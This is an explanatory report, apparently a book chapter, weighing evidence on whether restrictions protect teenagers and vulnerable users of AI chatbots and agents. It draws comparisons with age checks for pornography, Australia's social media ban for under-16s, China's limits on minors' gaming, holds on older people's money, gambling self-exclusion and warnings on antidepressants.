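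The result also depends on whether a study measures exposure, use or harm. Exposure is what the user encounters, such as the number of romantic messages a chatbot sends a fourteen-year-old. Use is the time she spends with it. Harm is what she suffers as a result, such as lost sleep or self-injury. Exposure and use are easier to measure than harm, so studies often measure them instead. But a filter may remove the romantic messages without reducing the time she spends with the chatbot, and a ban may end her use but leave her lonelier. For an agent with a payment card, the equivalents are the risky purchases it proposes, the payments it makes and the money its user loses.

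### OpenAI's tests for users under 18

In August 2026 OpenAI began including results from tests designed for teenage users in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers six kinds of risk, using some of the hardest cases from real conversations. A score of 1 would mean every reply followed OpenAI's rules for teenagers.

| Risk | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) |
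|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about 19% of the eating disorder cases. The failure rate in ordinary conversations should be much lower, because OpenAI chose difficult cases. OpenAI describes gains in some categories but reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models, so the improvements in the table may be due to chance.

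According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. The gains were largest on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI had built the rules for teenagers into a late stage of the model's training.

These tests measure exposure, and they do so only partly. They compare a new model with an older one, so they don't show how much the rules for teenagers contribute. If GPT-6 Astra gave adults equally safe answers about eating disorders, restricting teenagers would add nothing on that subject. The tests also leave out most of what an agent does. The same system card reports how safely GPT-6 Astra acts when it can use connected services, but it doesn't report this separately for teenagers, so a parent can't learn from it whether a fifteen-year-old's agent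 would refuse to order diet pills.

### Whether the protections reach teenagers

Safer answers help only the teenagers who receive them. Tests of ChatGPT in October 2026 showed that age prediction can fail to identify teenagers and that alerts can fail to reach their parents.

In an earlier test, in November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute found that OpenAI's first parental controls had delayed enforcement and allowed exposure to risky content, as well as the problem with purchases. The controls have changed since then, but TechRepublic notes that OpenAI still warns of delays before new settings take effect, and that some settings apply only to new conversations. A parent who turns off a feature may therefore not change a conversation their child already has open.

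After OpenAI introduced those first controls, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. These ratings reflect the reviewers' judgement of what could go wrong, not how many teenagers were harmed.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts, or how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. Common Sense Media expects low uptake, because most families didn't understand or adopt the parental controls on social media. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive told the US Senate that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%, had linked their account to a parent's. At that rate, even a perfect alert system in ChatGPT would reach the parents of only one teenager in 50. The content limits that OpenAI turns on by default probably do more good than the alerts, because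 they don't require a parent to set anything up.

### After a companion disappears

Character.AI created something close to a natural experiment in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for users under 18 but kept it for adults. No study appears to have followed the teenagers who lost their characters to see whether they slept more, saw more of their friends or moved to another app. Researchers have instead studied what people post online when an AI companion changes or disappears.

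*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 such disruptions, including Character.AI's limits on minors, the closure of whole services and the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Nineteen of them had enough Reddit discussion to analyse. The researchers used software to find language expressing anxiety, loneliness, suicidal feelings and other distress in 7.1 million posts and comments from the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after. To allow for changes in the general mood, they also tracked three unaffected forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant.

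After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal feelings rose by 11.5%. These changes are small in absolute terms. If 2% of posts expressed suicidal feelings before a disruption, about 2.2% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal feelings is also uncertain, and the true change could plausibly be anything from a 1% fall in the odds to a 25% rise.

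Loneliness seemed to rise less when companies helped users through the change, for example by letting them export their conversations, offering a farewell or pointing them to mental health support. Without such help, the odds of a post expressing loneliness rose about 49% further than with it (plausible range 7% to 108%), though the difference shrank over the following days. Suicidal language also rose more after disruptions that cut off an important part of the relationship than after those that only made the product less convenient.

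Do and colleagues found no sign that disruptions affecting minors or other vulnerable groups led to more distress than other disruptions, but they studied only 19 events, so this evidence is weak. They also give no separate estimate for Character.AI's restriction. Many of the posts may come from adults who kept their access, and the software can't reliably distinguish despair from an exaggerated complaint. They mostly selected events that had already provoked complaints, so ordinary product changes probably cause less distress than the study's averages suggest.

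The study's two-week window is a bigger problem for judging a ban, because it is long enough to detect the harm a ban causes but almost none of the harm it prevents. Distress at losing a companion appears at once, whereas better sleep or new friendships might take months.

Teenagers' own accounts are mixed. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI model had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17, though nobody verified the writers' ages. One writer had used an app to cope with mental health problems and lost access because they were a minor. Several accepted limits on sexual content but objected to also losing comfort and creative writing. Some wanted time to adjust and an alternative to use.

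Other posts describe the harm that restrictions are meant to prevent. One user had been giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends for a companion, and another had a panic attack when the site went down. Namvarpour and colleagues don't estimate how common either experience is. But the panic attack shows why the teenagers who would benefit most from leaving a companion may also suffer most if it disappears suddenly.

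Some of the restricted teenagers kept using Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a 2026 study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes its age limits as weakly enforced and easy to get around with a false age. The study's evidence for this is anecdotal, so it can't show how many succeeded. Others probably moved to other services. When a companion app called Soulmate closed, many of the 58 users in a survey that Do and colleagues cite tried to recreate their companion on another service.

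Campaigners hope that teenagers who lose access to a chatbot will talk to people instead. A 2025 Common Sense Media survey, reported by TechRepublic, gives some support to the worry that chatbots replace these conversations. A third of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a real person for an important conversation. But the survey doesn't show whether they would have talked to a person if they hadn't had the companion. A boy who told a chatbot that he was being bullied might otherwise have told his sister, or he might have told nobody.

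### Age checks for pornography

Displacement is easier to see in older cases, and the best data come from age checks for pornography in the United States. Since 2023, twenty-five states have required adult websites to verify that visitors are adults. Some large sites complied and others ignored the laws. Pornhub and several other prominent sites blocked everyone in most of the affected states, so a restriction meant for minors also shut out adults.

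Lang, Listyg and colleagues studied how state age-verification laws affected Google searches (*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, 2025; final version published as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, 2026). They compared each state that had a law with a mix of states that didn't, weighted to match its earlier searches. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, had risen by 23.6%. The result held across 3,200 versions of the analysis.

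Searches only hint at how much pornography people watched, and the percentages start from different totals, so subtracting one from another gives no net effect. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used records of individuals' browsing instead. They describe what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites:

- About 50 hours had always been on sites that never restricted access, and stayed there.
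- About 30 hours continued on the restricted sites through VPNs.
- About 10 hours moved from the restricted sites to unrestricted ones.
- About 10 hours stopped.

The restrictions therefore affected only half of the viewing, and about 80% of that half continued by another route. In the earlier worked example of a rare vulnerability, targeting stopped being worthwhile once about 26% of the restricted vulnerable users found an equally dangerous alternative. The 80% is a share of viewing hours, not of users, and a few heavy users may account for much of the evasion, but it is far above 26%.

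The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found that searches for VPNs jumped by 47% in the first week of a law and stayed high for about 20 weeks. It also cites surveys suggesting that minors use VPNs more than adults do. If so, the laws may deter more adults than teenagers.

We can't settle this with the data, because Lang and colleagues couldn't separate minors' searches from adults', and the 80% covers users of all ages. The laws may still protect some children well. An eleven-year-old who reaches an adult site by accident is unlikely to install a VPN to get back to it, though a determined sixteen-year-old may do so in five minutes. Neither study measured harm, and most research linking pornography to harm in teenagers is correlational, so we couldn't tell from even a large fall in viewing how much harm the laws had prevented.

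Restrictions on chatbots are similarly easy to evade. A teenager in New York could use a VPN to appear to be in New Jersey, or switch to a chatbot whose maker ignores the law. But a companion chatbot that remembers two years of conversations is harder to replace than a video. This may keep some teenagers on a service that limits what its characters say, and give others a stronger reason to evade a total ban.

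### Social media in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. In January 2026 the government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. TechRepublic reported in August that Meta had blocked more than 750,000.

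These totals show that companies acted, but they count accounts, not children. One girl may have had accounts on four services, including two she no longer used, and may have opened a fifth with a false birthday the next day. The totals also don't measure whether she sleeps better or has moved to an unmoderated group chat. Researchers have no obvious comparison group, because the law applied to the whole country at once. They can compare fifteen-year-olds with sixteen-year-olds, but these teenagers share friends, so a change for one group affects the other.

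A child without an account can still watch some videos. She loses access to private messages and personalised recommendations, which may be the riskiest parts, but she also loses any parental controls that an account would have. The same would happen if an AI company closed a teenager's account and she kept using its chatbot while logged out. Her parents would receive no alerts, and the company would have no history to use in predicting her age.

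### Playtime limits in China

China has gone further than any other large country in limiting how long minors can play online games. From November 2019, companies had to limit minors to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays, with no play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Players had to register with their real names, so companies could identify minors much more reliably than by asking players to type in a birthday.

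In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined about 7 billion hours of play from before and after the rules took effect. They counted play as heavy if an account was active for more than four hours a day on six days of the week. Heavy play didn't fall. An account became 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week, a rise the researchers considered too small to matter.

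The study's main weakness is that its data didn't identify minors. Suppose minors made up 20% of heavy players and the rules halved their heavy play. Heavy play overall would then fall by only 10%, and a small rise among adults could hide it. So the study shows that the rules didn't greatly reduce heavy play overall, but they may still have reduced it among children. The study also predates the stricter limits of 2021, which allow minors only one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. In 2022 a Chinese industry body reported that more than three-quarters of minors now played for less than three hours a week. The body represents games companies, which had an interest in that result, and children who play on a parent's account may not admit it.

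Borrowed accounts are the most likely explanation if the 2019 rules did fail. Registration identifies the owner of an account but not the person holding the phone, and an age token on a shared tablet would have the same problem. A personal AI agent may be harder to borrow than a game. A fifteen-year-old who uses his mother's assistant leaves his conversations where she can read them, which should put some teenagers off. But the agent may also act on her email and calendar, which makes borrowing much riskier for her.

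### Holds on older people's money

The most encouraging case is the protection of older people from financial exploitation. From 2016, many American states passed laws that let brokers and investment advisers report suspected exploitation of older clients and delay suspicious payments. Some states made reporting mandatory. Because states acted at different times, researchers could compare places that already had a law with places that didn't.

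*Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) found that the laws reduced suspected cases of exploitation by roughly 4% to 6%, based on the reports that financial firms file with the US Treasury. In an area with 1,000 suspected cases a year, that would mean 40 to 60 fewer.

The result is more convincing because reports fell. A law that tells staff to look for exploitation should produce more reports if the amount of exploitation stays the same, so a fall suggests that some of it stopped. But each report is only a suspicion, and victims who never noticed the theft don't appear in the data. The number of cases also doesn't show how much money people kept or how often a firm delayed a genuine payment. Some criminals may have moved to bank transfers or gift cards, which the laws didn't cover.

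A hold can stop an AI agent from spending an older man's money because it applies where the money is kept, whether he, his own agent or somebody else's agent gives the instruction. He can switch to another AI company in a minute, but his broker still has to release the money. Like FINRA's holds, though, these laws don't cover an agent's honest mistakes or its owner's foolish instructions.

### Gambling blocks that people choose

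Gamblers in Britain can restrict their own gambling. Many banks let customers block card payments to gambling companies, and several remove the block only two or three days after the customer asks. GAMSTOP, a free national scheme, lets people bar themselves for at least six months from all gambling websites licensed in Great Britain.

People who exclude themselves usually report improvement. Ladouceur and colleagues (2007) followed 161 gamblers in Quebec who had barred themselves from casinos, and found that their urge to gamble fell and their sense of control rose. The study had no comparison group, which matters more here than in most of the other cases. People tend to sign up at their worst moment, when they have already decided to stop, so many would have gambled less over the following months without any scheme.

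Even people who want to stop gambling often get around self-exclusion. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) surveyed about 1,000 online gamblers in Sweden, where a national self-exclusion scheme covers every licensed company. About 7% had excluded themselves, and 38% of those had gambled anyway, often on unlicensed foreign sites. The 38% figure is based on only about 70 people, and the true share who relapse is probably lower, because the survey recruited people who had gambled online in the past year and so missed those who had excluded themselves and stopped for good.

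A man with bipolar disorder who wants to limit his spending would do better to set the limit at his bank than inside one agent, because the bank's limit also covers every other agent that uses his card. A bank can recognise a casino payment by its merchant code, but no code identifies a purchase made during a manic episode. He would therefore have to limit the amount he can spend, and a low limit will sometimes block a sensible purchase, such as a fridge.

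### The warning on antidepressants

A case from medicine shows why good intentions may not be enough. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 trials of antidepressants in about 4,400 children and teenagers. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on a placebo, and nobody died by suicide. The FDA required a prominent warning on the packaging and urged doctors to watch young patients closely. It extended the warning to young adults in 2007.

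Treatment fell sharply after the warnings, even though they didn't ban anything. Lu and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 11 American health plans, covering millions of people. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among teenagers was 31% below the level predicted by the earlier trend. It was also 14.5% below the predicted level among adults over 30, whom the warnings didn't cover. Libby and colleagues (2007) found no significant rise in psychotherapy or other treatments to replace the drugs.

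Researchers disagree about whether suicide attempts and deaths then rose. Lu and colleagues found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a sign of suicide attempts, rose by 21.7% among teenagers, while deaths by suicide didn't change. Critics replied that this is a poor measure of attempts because it leaves out common overdoses such as paracetamol, and that other records showed no increase. In a 2024 review, Soumerai and colleagues examined the 11 studies they considered strongest and concluded that the warnings had led to less care and more suicides. The dispute isn't settled, because other causes could have affected the suicide rate over the same years. But there is little evidence that the warnings achieved their purpose of reducing suicide.

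Chatbots, like antidepressants, can help some distressed teenagers and endanger others. A company that bars all these teenagers from discussing their feelings with its chatbot may prevent a few terrible conversations but also many useful ones, and nervous companies may apply the same caution to adults. The comparison is imperfect because doctors could still prescribe antidepressants, and trials had shown that at least one, fluoxetine, helps depressed teenagers. No comparable evidence exists for companion apps, so losing one may harm a teenager less than losing an effective drug.

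### Why some restrictions worked better

The table compares the six older cases on four features that might explain their results.

| Restriction | Finding the right people | Switching | Chosen by the person | Help in its place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks for pornography | Poor where sites blocked everyone | Easy | No | None | About 10% less viewing; harm not measured |
| Australia's social media limit | Uncertain | Fairly easy | No | Little | Millions of accounts closed; effect on harm unknown |
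| China's playtime limits, 2019 | Good at registration, poor afterwards | Fairly easy with an adult's account | No | None | No fall in heavy play across all ages |
| Holds on older people's money | Fairly good, because staff need a suspicion as well as an age | Hard | No | Some, through contact with staff or the authorities | About 4–6% fewer suspected cases |
| Gambling self-exclusion | Very good | Easy on unlicensed sites | Yes | Sometimes | Improvement, but with no comparison group |
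| Antidepressant warnings | Good for age, poor for individual risk | Hard | No | Little | Much less treatment; effect on suicide disputed |

Reliably identifying the people at risk doesn't guarantee that restricting them will reduce harm. China could identify registered minors better than almost any AI company can today, but heavy gaming still didn't fall. Gambling self-exclusion schemes make almost no mistakes about who belongs to the group, because people sign themselves up, yet many of them still gamble.

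Ease of switching fits the results better. Where people could easily go elsewhere, many did. The holds and the antidepressant warnings were hard to avoid, because the client's money was in one account and the patient needed a prescription, and both changed what people did. A restriction that nobody can avoid has a large effect whether it is right or wrong, and these two may have had opposite effects on harm.

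The two cases differ in what people lost. A client whose payment to a fraudster doesn't go through has lost almost nothing, whereas a depressed teenager who doesn't get treatment has lost something that might have helped and got nothing in its place. This agrees with Do and colleagues' finding that AI companion users' loneliness rose further if the company offered no support. Both pieces of evidence are uncertain, but they come from very different settings.

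It is harder to say whether a limit works because people choose it. People who choose a limit are more determined to change than people who have one imposed on them, and no study here separates the effect of that determination from the effect of the limit itself. But letting people choose does answer the objection that limits are paternalistic, which is a good reason to offer the choice even if the effect is modest.

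Six cases are too few to test four explanations properly, especially when each study measured something different, and six other restrictions might have shown another pattern. Still, the pattern here gives reasonable grounds for expecting some AI restrictions to do better than others. A bank's delay on large payments is hard to avoid, whichever agent the customer uses, and takes away little if the payment is genuine. A ban on open-ended chat for minors is easy to avoid, and it removes something that a few of them relied on to get through the night. A limit on romantic roleplay falls between the two. A teenager who wants romance can find it elsewhere, but one who mainly wants somebody to talk to can keep using the same agent, with its crisis safeguards still on.
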